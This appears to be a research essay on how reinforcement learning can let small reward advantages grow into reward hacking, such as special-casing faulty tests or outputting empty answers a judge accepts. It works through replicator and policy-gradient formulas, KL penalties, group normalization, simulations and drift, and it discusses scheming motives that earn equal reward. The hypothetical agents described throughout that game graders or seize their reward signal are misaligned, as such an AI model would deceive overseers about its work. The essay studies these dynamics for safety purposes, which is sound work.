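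Barzdukas and colleagues provide evidence that updates do generalize. They fine-tuned small language models to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two personas, Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly when the prompt began "Distribution: A" and refused when it began "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. At first, the models used each persona about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, training only on questions labelled A. Afterwards, a model with one billion parameters used the Alice persona almost all the time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were identical. A model with 27 billion parameters went from 46% to 92% on A and also fell to zero on B.

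A variant of the experiment lets us estimate the rate. The model reasoned in either English or Chinese, and only Chinese reasoning led to correct answers on B, the training distribution. After 200 updates, the share of Chinese reasoning on B had risen from 42% to 97%, a gain of 3.8 units of log-odds. Most of this shift carried over to A, which was not used in training and where Chinese reasoning led the model to refuse. The share there rose from 40% to 95%, a gain of about 3.3.

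The reward gap on B was about 0.87, because the model was right 88% of the time when it reasoned in Chinese and almost never when it reasoned in English. Fitting each formula to the change on B gives η of about 0.022 under replicator dynamics and 0.23 under the ordinary gradient. If those values carried over, an exploit with p0 = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.005 would reach a majority after about 84,000 steps under the first formula and 8.6 million under the second. This extrapolation is very rough, because it leaves out the run's group normalization and KL penalty, and a large run with bigger batches could have a quite different η. It still suggests that an advantage of 0.005 could be negligible over a few hundred steps but decisive over a very long run.

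The experiment cannot distinguish between the formulas because both personas and both languages started near 50%. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the factor p(1 − p) varies only between 0.09 and 0.25, so growth looks similar under either formula. A better test would start with a rare exploit and plot its log-odds against training steps. Replicator dynamics predict a straight line, while the ordinary gradient predicts a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

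Another test is to train on two behaviours that earn the same reward. Under replicator dynamics the ratio between them stays fixed, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient it keeps shifting toward the more common one. They also gave one policy a share of 15% and another 5%, then trained on questions from 2025 that both could answer. Afterwards the model still did badly on questions from 2026, which only the rarer policy could answer. That fits the ordinary gradient, but a fixed ratio of three to one would have given much the same result, because the experimenters always took the model's most likely output.

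The ordinary-gradient formula therefore gives a better first estimate for a rare exploit that spreads only through its own successes. The replicator formula is better once the exploit is fairly common, or as a cautious estimate when related behaviour may be making the exploit more common.

### How much a KL penalty holds back

Without a penalty, both formulas take p to 1 eventually, however small Δ is. A KL penalty changes the end point as well as the speed. Consider a single task on which the exploit earns δ more, and let p0 be its probability under the reference model. Training then maximizes

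pδ − β [p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))]

where the expression in brackets is the KL divergence from the reference model. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

δ − β [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p0/(1 − p0))] = 0

so the log-odds at the optimum equal the starting log-odds plus δ/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general form, in which each output's log-probability shifts by its reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs.

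An exploit with p0 = 0.0001 needs a log-odds shift of 9.2 to reach a majority, so the break-even gap is 9.2β, or about 0.46 for β = 0.05 and 0.09 for β = 0.01. Much smaller gaps have very little effect, no matter how long training continues. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 shifts the log-odds by 0.2 and raises the exploit's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.00012.

The penalty weakens quickly as β falls because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, the same gap of 0.01 shifts the log-odds by 10 and makes the exploit the majority behaviour. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about diversity, noting that at a weight of 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single solution.

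The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual penalty falls on making rare behaviour common, whereas the forward divergence, which some methods use instead, is heavy when the trained model stops doing something that the reference model often does. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty the best-paid strategy takes at least a share 1 − ε of attempts once its reward lead divided by β reaches (1 − p0)/ε. For a majority, ε is one half, so a gap of about 2β is enough. The exploit's rarity hardly enters into it:

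| Penalty weight β | Break-even gap, usual KL, p0 = 1 in 10,000 | Usual KL, p0 = 1 in a million | Forward KL, either p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, but a real run may end elsewhere. It may stop before the optimum, because the penalty also slows training's approach to it. Under replicator dynamics with β = 0.05 and a gap of 0.5 in every episode, the exploit needs about 51/η steps to reach a majority, compared with 18/η without the penalty. A run can also overshoot the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network can easily learn to produce one valid output with near certainty but struggles to reproduce the reference model's spread over all valid outputs. When β is small, training therefore tends to collapse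 onto a few outputs instead of reaching the theoretical optimum. The break-even gap is most reliable when β is larger.

This protection exists only if developers still use the penalty, and Lambert reports that many set-ups for training reasoning models leave it out. In published experiments, Rad and colleagues set β to 0 in their coding runs to isolate the effect of reward, while Barzdukas and colleagues used 0.04 in the experiment with English and Chinese reasoning. A β of 0.04 would put the break-even gap at 0.37 for a one-in-10,000 exploit. Both used small models, and their choices don't establish what settings the largest runs of 2026 use. When a run's settings are unknown, the penalty can't be counted on to stop a small advantage.

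### How group normalization enlarges small gaps

Rad and colleagues show that GRPO's normalization divides δ, the difference in expected reward between two classes of attempt, by the standard deviation of the rewards. The resulting ratio drives training, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what else makes the rewards vary.

With pass/fail rewards, normalization enlarges the expected reward gap only modestly. For groups of eight, averaged over the possible numbers of passes, it multiplies the gap by about 1.9 when the pass rate is 50%, and by at most the square root of 7, about 2.6, when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If special-casing a faulty test raises the pass rate by one percentage point, the normalized gap is only 0.02 to 0.03.

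Finer-grained rewards can behave very differently. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for correct code and a bonus of 0.01 for long comments. The bonus has little effect while the model still fails some attempts. Once every attempt succeeds, only the bonus varies, and if just one attempt has long comments, normalization multiplies its bonus by roughly 260. The pressure towards an unwanted habit can therefore grow as the model gets better at the task, even if the grader doesn't change.

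When nothing else varies, the size of the gap cancels out, so it doesn't affect the speed. Under the ordinary gradient with groups of eight, a habit that starts at p0 = 0.0001 and is rewarded on every task needs about 3,800/η steps to reach a majority, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 0.5. Without normalization, it would need a million/η steps with a bonus of 0.01. Rad and colleagues' formula gives only about 200/η because it uses the spread over all the attempts the model might make. At such a low p0, however, most groups of eight contain no example of the habit and produce no update, so 3,800/η is more realistic.

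Two runs with the same Δ can therefore have very different training pressures. In the earlier example, one run reached a Δ of 0.005 through frequent small rewards for long comments, and the other reached it through rare faulty tests. If nothing else varies within the groups, normalization makes the gap per divergent task the same in both runs. Divergent tasks are fifty times as common in the comment run, so the total pressure is fifty times as large there.

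Normalization also weakens the KL penalty if developers apply the penalty separately from the normalized reward, as the original version of GRPO does. The log-odds then shift by δ divided by the product of β and the reward spread. With a spread of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the break-even gap for a one-in-10,000 exploit falls from 0.46 to about 0.05.

### When the model can recognize divergent episodes

Averaging the gap over all episodes makes sense for a model that uses the exploit at the same rate everywhere. But a coding agent may recognize when a test contradicts its instructions, and can then special-case at different rates on faulty and sound tests. On faulty tests the gap is δ, not Δ. Only a share f of the batch comes from such tasks, so under the replicator formula the log-odds of special-casing on them rise by η × f × δ per step, which is again ηΔ. On sound tests the exploit earns nothing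 extra, so reward does not push the agent either way.

Without a KL penalty, the frequency f thus affects how long the agent takes to learn to exploit nearly every faulty test, but not whether it eventually does. With δ = 0.5 and p0 = 0.0001, the exploit reaches a majority of attempts on faulty tests after about 184/η steps if one task in ten is faulty, 1,840/η if one in a hundred is, and 18,400/η if one in a thousand is. Under the ordinary gradient, all three training times are longer, but they scale with frequency in the same way.

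A KL penalty does not change this conclusion, because the penalty for exploiting faulty tests applies only as often as the reward does, so the fraction of faulty tasks, f, cancels. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the log-odds of exploiting a faulty test rise by 10, which raises the exploit's probability from 0.01% to 69% whether one task in ten is faulty or one in a thousand. An agent that cannot recognize faulty tests has to exploit everywhere or nowhere, so its log-odds shift by Δ/β. If 1% of tasks are faulty, that shift is only 0.1, and the exploit's probability stays close to 0.01%. Cutting the error rate therefore protects much better against an agent that cannot spot the errors than against one that can.

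With an idealized natural gradient, f would not affect the speed. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the update for each situation does not depend on how the starting situations are distributed. Training on sampled batches cannot achieve this independence, because a faulty test does not affect the updates until it is sampled.

An agent that can tell two kinds of episode apart won't necessarily learn about them separately. The models that Barzdukas and colleagues trained distinguished distribution A from distribution B, since each persona behaved differently on the two, yet training on one distribution changed the choice of persona on both. A coding agent could likewise start special-casing sound tests after learning to special-case faulty ones. If special-casing doesn't reduce reward on sound tests, training won't correct it there.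 If it does, by wasting time or breaking working code, training on those episodes will discourage it, and they outnumber the faulty ones by (1 − f)/f to one.

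## Simulated competition between faithful and exploiting policies

The effect of a third behaviour, failure, is clearest in a model that Geodesic simulated in July 2026. On a single task, the policy can fail, attempt the task faithfully, or hack, which collects the reward without completing the task. Geodesic assumes that the policy can solve 80% of tasks faithfully and that the hack always works. A faithful attempt therefore earns 0.8 on average, a hack earns 1.0 and a failure earns nothing. In the notation used here, δ is 0.2 and f is 1, so Δ is also 0.2, which is a large advantage.

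### Which solution the policy learns first

Under the ordinary gradient, each action's logit moves at every step by

η × (the action's probability) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

If faithful attempts and hacks start out equally likely, the hack wins. If the hack starts out rarer, the policy can learn the faithful solution first, but with more updates it veers sharply towards the hack. Geodesic suggests that readers try this in an interactive version of the model by starting with the hack at a disadvantage and then raising the number of updates.

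While nearly every attempt fails, the average reward is close to zero, so a faithful attempt earns about 0.8 more than the average and a hack about 1.0 more. Under the update rule, the hack's logit therefore rises faster only if hacks are at least 0.8 times as common as faithful attempts.

Once faithful attempts make up most of the sample, the average reward approaches 0.8. Faithful attempts then barely beat the average, and training stops strengthening them. The hack still beats the average by 0.2, down from 1.0 at the start, so it keeps becoming more common. If faithful attempts succeeded 99% of the time, the average would approach 0.99 and the hack's advantage would shrink to 0.01.

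Geodesic holds the faithful success rate at 80% throughout. In a real run it would probably rise, so the size of the remaining advantage depends on how good the model becomes at the honest solution. The same rule gives the number of steps until hacks make up 90% of attempts, for two illustrative starting mixes:

| Starting mix | Faithful attempts earn 0.80 | Faithful attempts earn 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
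| 94% failures, 3% faithful, 3% hacks | 39/η | 440/η |
| 94% failures, 5% faithful, 1% hacks | 760/η | 396,000/η |

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.01 delays the hack about elevenfold from an equal start, and more than 500-fold when the hack starts at a fifth of the faithful rate. Part of the 500-fold delay comes directly from the gap being 20 times smaller. The rest comes from how rare the hack becomes while the policy is learning the faithful solution. With a gap of 0.2, the hack falls to a low of one for every 120 faithful attempts after about 200/η steps, compared with a low of one for every 3,500 with a gap of 0.01. The hack then recovers from a lower level at a slower rate, and the delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

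A modest early lead can therefore protect a faithful policy for a very long time if the model is nearly as good at the honest solution as at the exploit. The lead matters much less if honest attempts still fail a fifth of the time. Geodesic's rule omits group normalization, which would enlarge the last 0.01 only modestly with pass/fail rewards.

### How an early lead grows

Geodesic calls this self-reinforcement of early leads "rich-get-richer" dynamics. It follows from the first factor in the update rule. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage over the average, so their logits move at different speeds only because one occurs more often. The more common action gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

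Suppose a policy fails 85% of the time and has two solutions that earn the same reward, using the first 10% of the time and the second 5%. By the time training has reduced failures to about 4%, the policy uses the first solution roughly 88% of the time and the second roughly 8%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 11:1.

This applies to motives as well as actions. In another version of the model, Geodesic replaces the actions with three patterns of thought. One usually fails. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, complete the training task equally often, but the misaligned one leads to bad behavior elsewhere. Because these two earn equal rewards (δ = 0), reward provides no pressure against the misaligned pattern, and whichever starts out more common takes over. Runs with different starting splits produce identical success curves in training, but only the run that starts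 with more of the aligned pattern generalizes well.

Geodesic adds in a footnote that the tie might not be exact. A scheming motive may occasionally lead the model to defect instead of completing the task, and so produce the rewarded action slightly less reliably. Training might then shift weight to the honest motive, even if that motive began far rarer. A small gap can therefore favour the intended goal too, though by the same arithmetic it would need a long run to overcome a large initial disadvantage.

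### Identical starts with different endings

All of this assumes that each update follows the exact average gradient. Geodesic also simulated updates based on sampled attempts, using RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. RLOO matches GRPO when developers make one update per batch and skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

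In one test, two actions earned the same reward and started out equally likely. The exact gradient favours neither, but twenty simulated runs ended with different policies, because whichever action by chance appeared more often in the first few groups gained a lead that then grew. The final policies varied less with large batches and a low learning rate.

Geodesic repeated the contest between faithful attempts and hacks from four starting points, using small batches and large steps. From some starting points, the final policies varied widely between runs. Some runs ended at the hack because they happened to sample it early, even from starting points where the exact gradient reached the faithful solution within the same number of updates.

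With 94% failures, 5% faithful attempts and 1% hacks, a first group of eight attempts contains a faithful attempt but no hack about 31% of the time, and a hack but no faithful attempt about 5% of the time. So among runs whose first group contains only one of the two solutions, roughly one in seven begins by reinforcing the hack. If the step size is large, that one update may reverse the faithful solution's initial lead, so a single run is weak evidence about a small advantage in either direction.

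Geodesic offers these models as aids to intuition and says they "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave the same way. The results depend on the softmax form of the policy, which may exaggerate or understate the influence of the starting point. Geodesic doesn't know how long a worse behaviour can remain dominant when there are many more than three actions, and it leaves open whether developers could discard runs whose first few steps went badly.

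### The proof that the higher reward eventually wins

Geodesic cites a proof by Barzdukas and colleagues for the claim that the exact dynamics always end at the hack. The proof covers any number of fixed policies mixed with softmax weights. It uses e raised to minus each policy's logit, which we will call the policy's rarity because it is large for rare policies and small for common ones.

The difference in rarity between two policies changes by the difference in their rewards multiplied by a running total, which depends on training as a whole and is the same for every pair. Most of the proof shows that this total grows without limit. As it grows, a policy with lower reward than the best one becomes ever rarer relative to it, and its weight tends to zero. This holds for any positive starting weight and any reward difference, however small.

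The same step explains why early leads grow. If two policies earn the same top reward, the difference between their rarities stays fixed while both rarities fall. In the example of two equally good solutions, the rarities begin at 10 and 20. When the first has dropped to 1, the second is at 11, which gives the ratio of eleven to one.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the less common of two equally good policies eventually keeps any share. A short argument suggests that it doesn't. Under this rule the sum of the logits is constant, so the product of the rarities is too. The rarity of every worse policy grows without limit, so the rarity of at least one highest-reward policy must fall to zero. This must be the policy that started out most common, because the differences in rarity among the highest-reward policies are fixed.

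The theorem assumes exact gradients, no KL penalty, unlimited training and policies whose own behaviour never changes. It does not specify how quickly the policy with the higher reward wins. In the table above, a policy with a reward advantage of 0.01 wins from both starting mixes, as the theorem requires, but takes 900 times as long from the less favourable one.

### Language models with several policies to choose from

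Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model behaves like such a mixture. Besides the runs with two personas, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate twenty policies. Each policy answered multiple-choice questions that carried three of six labels, A to F, and refused the rest. None of the twenty dominated before reinforcement learning began. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, D or F.

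Only one policy answers under all three of those labels, and nine others answer under two. If a policy is right on about 60% of the questions it answers, the best policy gets an average reward of 0.6 and the other nine get 0.4, a gap of 0.2, the same as in Geodesic's model. The model being trained followed the best policy on around one attempt in twenty at the start and on nearly all attempts by the end, in a run of at most 1,000 steps. Its accuracy rose to roughly 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on the other three.

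The experiment with questions labelled by year had a second round. The first round rewarded answers to 2025 questions, which two policies could answer, and the more common of the two rose to 81% of responses. The researchers then trained on questions labelled 2026, which only the rarer policy could answer. That policy rose from at most 19% of responses to 96%. A policy that loses one round of training can therefore still win a later round in which the reward favours it. If the same holds for exploits, a long period of faithful behaviour would not show that training had removed an exploit.

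The researchers also checked that the effect didn't depend on artificial labels. They made one persona answer science questions and refuse reading-comprehension questions, and the other do the reverse. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from about 37% to zero.

These results make it more plausible that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has. They provide little evidence about small advantages, because the reward gap was usually the whole difference between answering and refusing. No winning policy started at a frequency much below one in twenty. The models were small, and the researchers had installed the policies by fine-tuning on transcripts. Barzdukas and colleagues report that they could relax the artificial features one at a time but found it hard to relax them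 together.

### Many environments at once

Geodesic's policy faces a single task, but developers train on many environments, each with its own tasks and grader. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, presents a toy model of how the diversity of environments affects reward-seeking. The author sorts attempts into those in which the policy reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't.

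In each environment, let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts. The reward-seeking skill, R, is the average reward of those attempts. The local skill, S, is the average reward of the others, which rely on habits suited to that environment. The expected reward is then

pR + (1 − p)S

Training increases p while the skill gap, R − S, is positive. Unlike the rewards in Geodesic's model, both skills improve with practice and can eventually reach the same maximum. Each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a rare way of reasoning gets little practice. The author calls the speed at which a skill improves its learnability.

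In one environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start out more skilled than local habits, which catch up so slowly that p has time to grow. Or it may start level but improve fast enough to pull ahead. If local habits catch up first, p stops rising while it is still small. The outcome depends on a temporary skill gap, which can arise without any grading error. For example, thinking about what the grader wants might help a model work out what an unfamiliar task requires.

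Adding environments matters because what a model learns in one can transfer to others. A model that learns to reason about the grader in one environment may do so more often, and better, in others. Local habits are likely to transfer less. When all environments are alike, the equations reduce to those for a single environment whose learnabilities increase with the number of environments. If the reward-seeking skill transfers much better than local skills do, training on enough environments will usually favour reward-seeking.

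The author then looked for the critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It was larger when reward-seeking started out rarer. The relation between starting probability and critical diversity was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

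A simpler calculation suggests how such a line can arise. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a skill gap of 0.2 in every environment, and the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 500/η steps as local habits improve. Suppose also that every environment strengthens the same shared tendency to seek reward. Each environment then contributes a push of 0.2 × 500 = 100 over the whole run. Under the ordinary gradient, a tendency that starts at one in 10,000 needs a total push of about 10,000 to reach a majority, which takes 100 environments. A tendency that starts at one in 100,000 needs 1,000 environments, which gives a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Under replicator dynamics, the one-in-10,000 tendency would need a push of only 9.2, which a single environment would supply. Diversity of environments therefore matters most when the tendency starts growing slowly, as it does under the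 ordinary gradient.

The author also simulated environments that differed from one another. Transfer was weaker between more distant environments, and starting skills and learnabilities varied at random. The number of environments ranged from 1 to 10,000. The author tried three ways of spreading them out, including one in 100 dimensions, and all three produced similar slopes. The absolute numbers mean little, because the author rescaled the distances in each version to keep the critical diversity within a convenient range. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the simulation code.

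If the relation holds in real training, it supports Mallen and Shlegeris's expectation that varied grading errors favour a general tendency over narrow habits, and Δ alone would not predict the outcome. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with English and Chinese reasoning gives some support to the idea of transfer, but the questions differed only in their labels, and the researchers had taught the model both ways of reasoning beforehand.

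### Objections to the environment model

The author describes several assumptions as strong and unrealistic: each attempt either is or is not reward-seeking, a single number describes the tendency to seek reward, contributions from different environments add up, and getting better at a task through local habits doesn't help reward-seeking attempts, or vice versa. The author thinks a somewhat better simulation would let reward-seeking benefit from local skills, since a model seeking a high score can still use everything it knows about writing code. That change would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

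One commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for acquiring and using skills, and gave two cases in which this would matter. If reward-seeking works almost everywhere while local habits don't, learning it once is easier than learning thousands of separate habits, and training should arrive at it whatever its starting weight. But if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, it adds to the penalty without adding any benefit, and training should keep improving the local skill instead.

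A loss of reward can change the final outcome of training as well as its speed. In the author's model, the skill gap shrinks to zero as both skills reach the maximum, so the pressure disappears. If working out what the grader wants also reduces reward in every episode, the gap ends below zero, and further training gradually removes the tendency it had earlier encouraged, unless grading errors add more reward than is lost. The author acknowledges leaving out one source of such losses, penalties for long reasoning.

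Another commenter agreed that learnability was a useful addition but doubted that it necessarily favours reward-seeking, because a drive specific to one context might make the best strategy there more obvious and so easier to learn. The commenter who asked for a cost also pointed out that generality does not define reward-seeking, since arithmetic transfers widely too. More diverse training could therefore strengthen ordinary reasoning skills as well as any tendency to think about the grader, and the toy model does not show which would transfer better.

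The model does not separate good outcomes from bad ones, as its author confirmed in an exchange with a commenter. The commenter imagined an agent whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise, or encourage healthy routines as intended. An agent that had learned to force people to exercise without thinking about reward would be on the same side of the comparison as an intended-goal model. The straight line therefore describes when explicit reward-seeking wins, but a habit of special-casing faulty tests could spread long before that.

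The author considers testing the model on existing training runs hopeless because too many things vary at once, and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about the grader gives a measurable skill gap, then fine-tune a language model until it reasons this way often enough for reinforcement learning to act on it. Training on one environment at a time would show whether reward-seeking takes over faster when the gap is larger, and how much of the change carries over to other environments. Training on larger and larger sets of environments would then show whether adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting probability.

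## The smallest advantage that training can detect

The replicator equation treats a population as infinitely large, so even the slightest advantage eventually wins. Real populations are finite, and a gene variant can spread or disappear just because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Biologists call this genetic drift. A small reward advantage is subject to similar chance effects, and biologists worked out decades ago when chance outweighs an advantage.

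### When selection stops mattering

A variant's selection coefficient, s, is its relative reproductive advantage. With s = 0.001, carriers leave 0.1% more offspring on average. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the real population's size.

In 1968 Motoo Kimura proposed that most evolutionary change at the molecular level comes from neutral variants spreading by drift. Tomoko Ohta later extended the theory to variants with slight effects, as *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* recounts. The main result, as *The Case for Junk DNA* states it, is that a slightly helpful or harmful variant behaves like a neutral one if the size of s is below 1/Ne. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough boundaries for the product of Ne and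 s. Drift determines a variant's fate when the product is far below 1, and selection does when it is far above 10. Both matter for Ohta's "nearly neutral" variants, which lie in between.

Kimura also calculated the chance that a variant takes over completely. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* notes that this chance is 1/N for a new neutral variant in a population of N, and that for a harmful one it shrinks exponentially as the population grows. In a population of 100, Kimura's formula gives a helpful variant with s = 0.001 a 1.1% chance, compared with 1% for a neutral variant and 0.9% for an equally harmful one. In a population of a million, the helpful variant has about a 0.2% chance, 2,000 times that of a neutral variant, and the harmful one has almost no chance. Even then, drift eliminates the helpful variant 499 times out of 500, usually while it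 is still rare.

### What plays the part of population size

Reinforcement learning usually trains one model, so there is no population in the ordinary sense. There is a finite sample of attempts, which Rad and colleagues treat as the source of drift. For a behaviour with probability p, they add a random term to the average change in p. Its typical size is proportional to

η × √(p(1 − p)/G)

where G is the number of attempts in a group. The expression p(1 − p)/G is the variance of the behaviour's share in a random sample of G attempts. The same expression appears in the Wright–Fisher model, the standard biological model of drift, in which each generation is a random draw from the one before. Because the noise falls as one over the square root of G, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

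This noise is present even if the grader never makes a mistake. For GRPO, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* splits it into noise from which attempts happen to be sampled and noise from estimating each attempt's advantage by comparing it with only a few others.

Matching the two models term by term shows what corresponds to Ne. Suppose each training step uses B attempts whose rewards have standard deviation σ. Under replicator dynamics, p changes by ηΔp(1 − p) on average, with a variance of η²σ²p(1 − p)/B. In the Wright–Fisher model the average change is sp(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p)/Ne. So

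s = ηΔ, Ne = B/(η²σ²), and Ne × s = BΔ/(ησ²)

The effective population is therefore large when batches are large and steps are small, because the model then averages over many attempts before it changes much. The same ratio, BΔ/(ησ²), governs the ordinary policy gradient, where an exploit's rarity slows its average growth but also slows the random movement of its log-odds. The exploit's log-odds rise by one unit before they fall by one in 55% of runs if the ratio is 0.1, 88% if it is 1, and nearly 100% if it is 10. These figures agree well with the biologists' boundaries.

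A rough example uses 256 attempts per step, a reward standard deviation of 0.5, and the step size of 0.23 that the ordinary-gradient formula gave for Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with English and Chinese reasoning. An advantage of 0.005 then has a ratio of about 22, so selection would decide the outcome if training lasted long enough. An advantage of 0.0002 has a ratio of about 0.9 and is nearly neutral. An advantage of 0.005 would also be nearly neutral with only 8 attempts per step.

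### How many episodes it takes to detect a gap

A run may end long before selection has had time to act. Suppose someone compares the average reward of attempts that use the exploit with the average of those that don't. Among N episodes, about pN contain the exploit. The other average is almost exact because it includes so many attempts, so the standard error of the difference is about σ/√(pN). Setting this equal to the advantage gives

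N = σ²/(pΔ²)

With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.005, the exploit's advantage equals one standard error after 10,000 episodes that use the exploit. If the exploit appears once in 10,000 episodes, that takes 100 million episodes in total. Even then, chance would make the exploit look worse than the intended behaviour about 16% of the time. Reaching three standard errors would take 900 million episodes.

The 100-million-episode figure also applies to policy gradient training, even though it doesn't involve this comparison explicitly. Each attempt that uses the exploit changes the exploit's log-odds by an amount whose mean is proportional to Δ and whose standard deviation is proportional to σ. The total mean change grows with the number of attempts, while the random variation grows with its square root, so the two become equal after 100 million episodes, whatever the step size. With the settings above,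 the exploit would still be rare at that point, only about 5% more common than at the start, and would take more than two billion episodes to appear in most attempts.

### Why concentrated gaps are easier to learn

All this assumes that the advantage of 0.005 is spread evenly over every episode. Now suppose that it comes from a gap of 0.5 in the 1% of tasks with a faulty test, and that the learner can tell those tasks apart. Only pfN attempts use the exploit on a faulty test, but the gap there is 100 times as large, so

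N = σ²/(pfδ²)

which is one million episodes. About 10,000 of them have a faulty test, and on average one of those contains the exploit. A single attempt is enough to reach one standard error because the gap is as large as the standard deviation.

| How an average advantage of 0.005 arises | Exploit attempts needed | Episodes if p = 1 in 10,000 | Episodes if p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.005 in every episode | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million |
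| Gap of 0.05 in 10% of episodes | 100 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Gap of 0.5 in 1% of episodes | 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |

For a given average advantage, concentrating it in a share f of episodes reduces the number of episodes needed to detect it by a factor of 1/f. Developers can therefore delay detection more by reducing the reward gap than by reducing how often it occurs. Halving the number of faulty tests doubles the number of episodes needed, while halving what the exploit earns on each faulty test quadruples it.

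Training can detect a rare exploit more easily when the model is already very good at its ordinary work. Group-based training compares attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt earns the same reward adds no noise. If the model reliably passes all the sound tests, only the faulty ones cause rewards to vary, and the number of episodes required falls to one million, even if the model can't tell faulty tests from sound ones.

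### Tasks on which the reward hardly varies

Training can also miss an exploit when reward varies too little. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if much higher reward is possible. The paper extended the result to PPO, an earlier algorithm whose clipping GRPO also uses. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so inputs whose reward varies little still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

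The faulty median test, where special-casing raises the reward from 0 to 1, is such an input. If the model special-cases once in 10,000 attempts, the standard deviation of the reward is only 0.01, so even the largest possible reward gap produces a tiny gradient.

Group normalization changes how often this signal arrives and how strong it is. *DRIFT* (2026) explains that a group of n pass/fail attempts provides no gradient if all pass or all fail, which becomes likely when a task is very hard or very easy. At a pass rate of q, the probability of no gradient is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. For groups of eight, at least 80% of groups provide a signal when the pass rate is between about 18% and 82%. On the faulty median test, only one group in 1,250 does. Normalization enlarges the lone success in that group, so the model receives a strong push toward the exploit very occasionally instead of a weak one at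 every step.

Some developers discard uninformative groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, reports that the GRPO variant DAPO does this. Discarding these groups saves computation but can also make the model learn an exploit faster. If 90% of groups have uniform rewards and developers replace them with groups whose rewards vary, groups in which some attempts have already exploited a faulty test make up ten times as large a share of the training data.

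### Whether noise protects the intended goal

Noise in the reward slows a model's learning from small grading errors, and an exploit that never appears in the sample receives no reinforcement. Rad and colleagues show that, in their equations, training can never create a behaviour whose starting probability is exactly zero. But a language model gives almost every possible output some small probability, so in practice how well noise and limited sampling protect the model depends on the length of the run.

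Once the exploit appears, noise can make it either rarer or more common, and a lucky early sample can start its growth. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a model on mathematics problems against an AI judge giving pass/fail verdicts, in ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. Training collapsed in five of the runs within about 170 steps, mostly because the model settled on empty answers that the judge accepted.

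The effect of one lucky sample depends on the step size and the batch size. With the step size of 0.23 and batch of 256 used above, a single success in a group of eight makes the exploit only about 0.2% more common. One sample could start a takeover in Geodesic's simulations because they used small batches and large steps. In large-batch training, an exploit probably needs either many lucky samples or a real reward advantage to take over.

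Noise also changes the balance between behaviours that earn equal rewards. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses a model with several correct solutions and adds Wright–Fisher noise that depends on batch size. In its equations, GRPO alone favours none of the correct solutions, but the noise randomly shifts the model's mix of solutions until only one or a few remain. The paper concludes that batch noise often speeds up this loss of variety. If an intended-goal model and a signal-exploiting model earned the same reward, noise could therefore remove either one.

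Drift of this kind can be too slow to notice in a short run. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on programming tasks whose standard tests accept some wrong programs. Wrong programs that passed earned the same reward as correct ones. Zhang tracked them by counting rewarded programs that failed a much larger set of extra tests, although an audit of the main model's programs confirmed only about half of these as wrong. Programs that failed the extra tests made up about 14.5% of that model's rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend over 400 steps and five seeds. Extending training to 800 steps did not increase this share either. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so the grader was rewarding existing mistakes, and the main model does not seem to have learned new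 ones.

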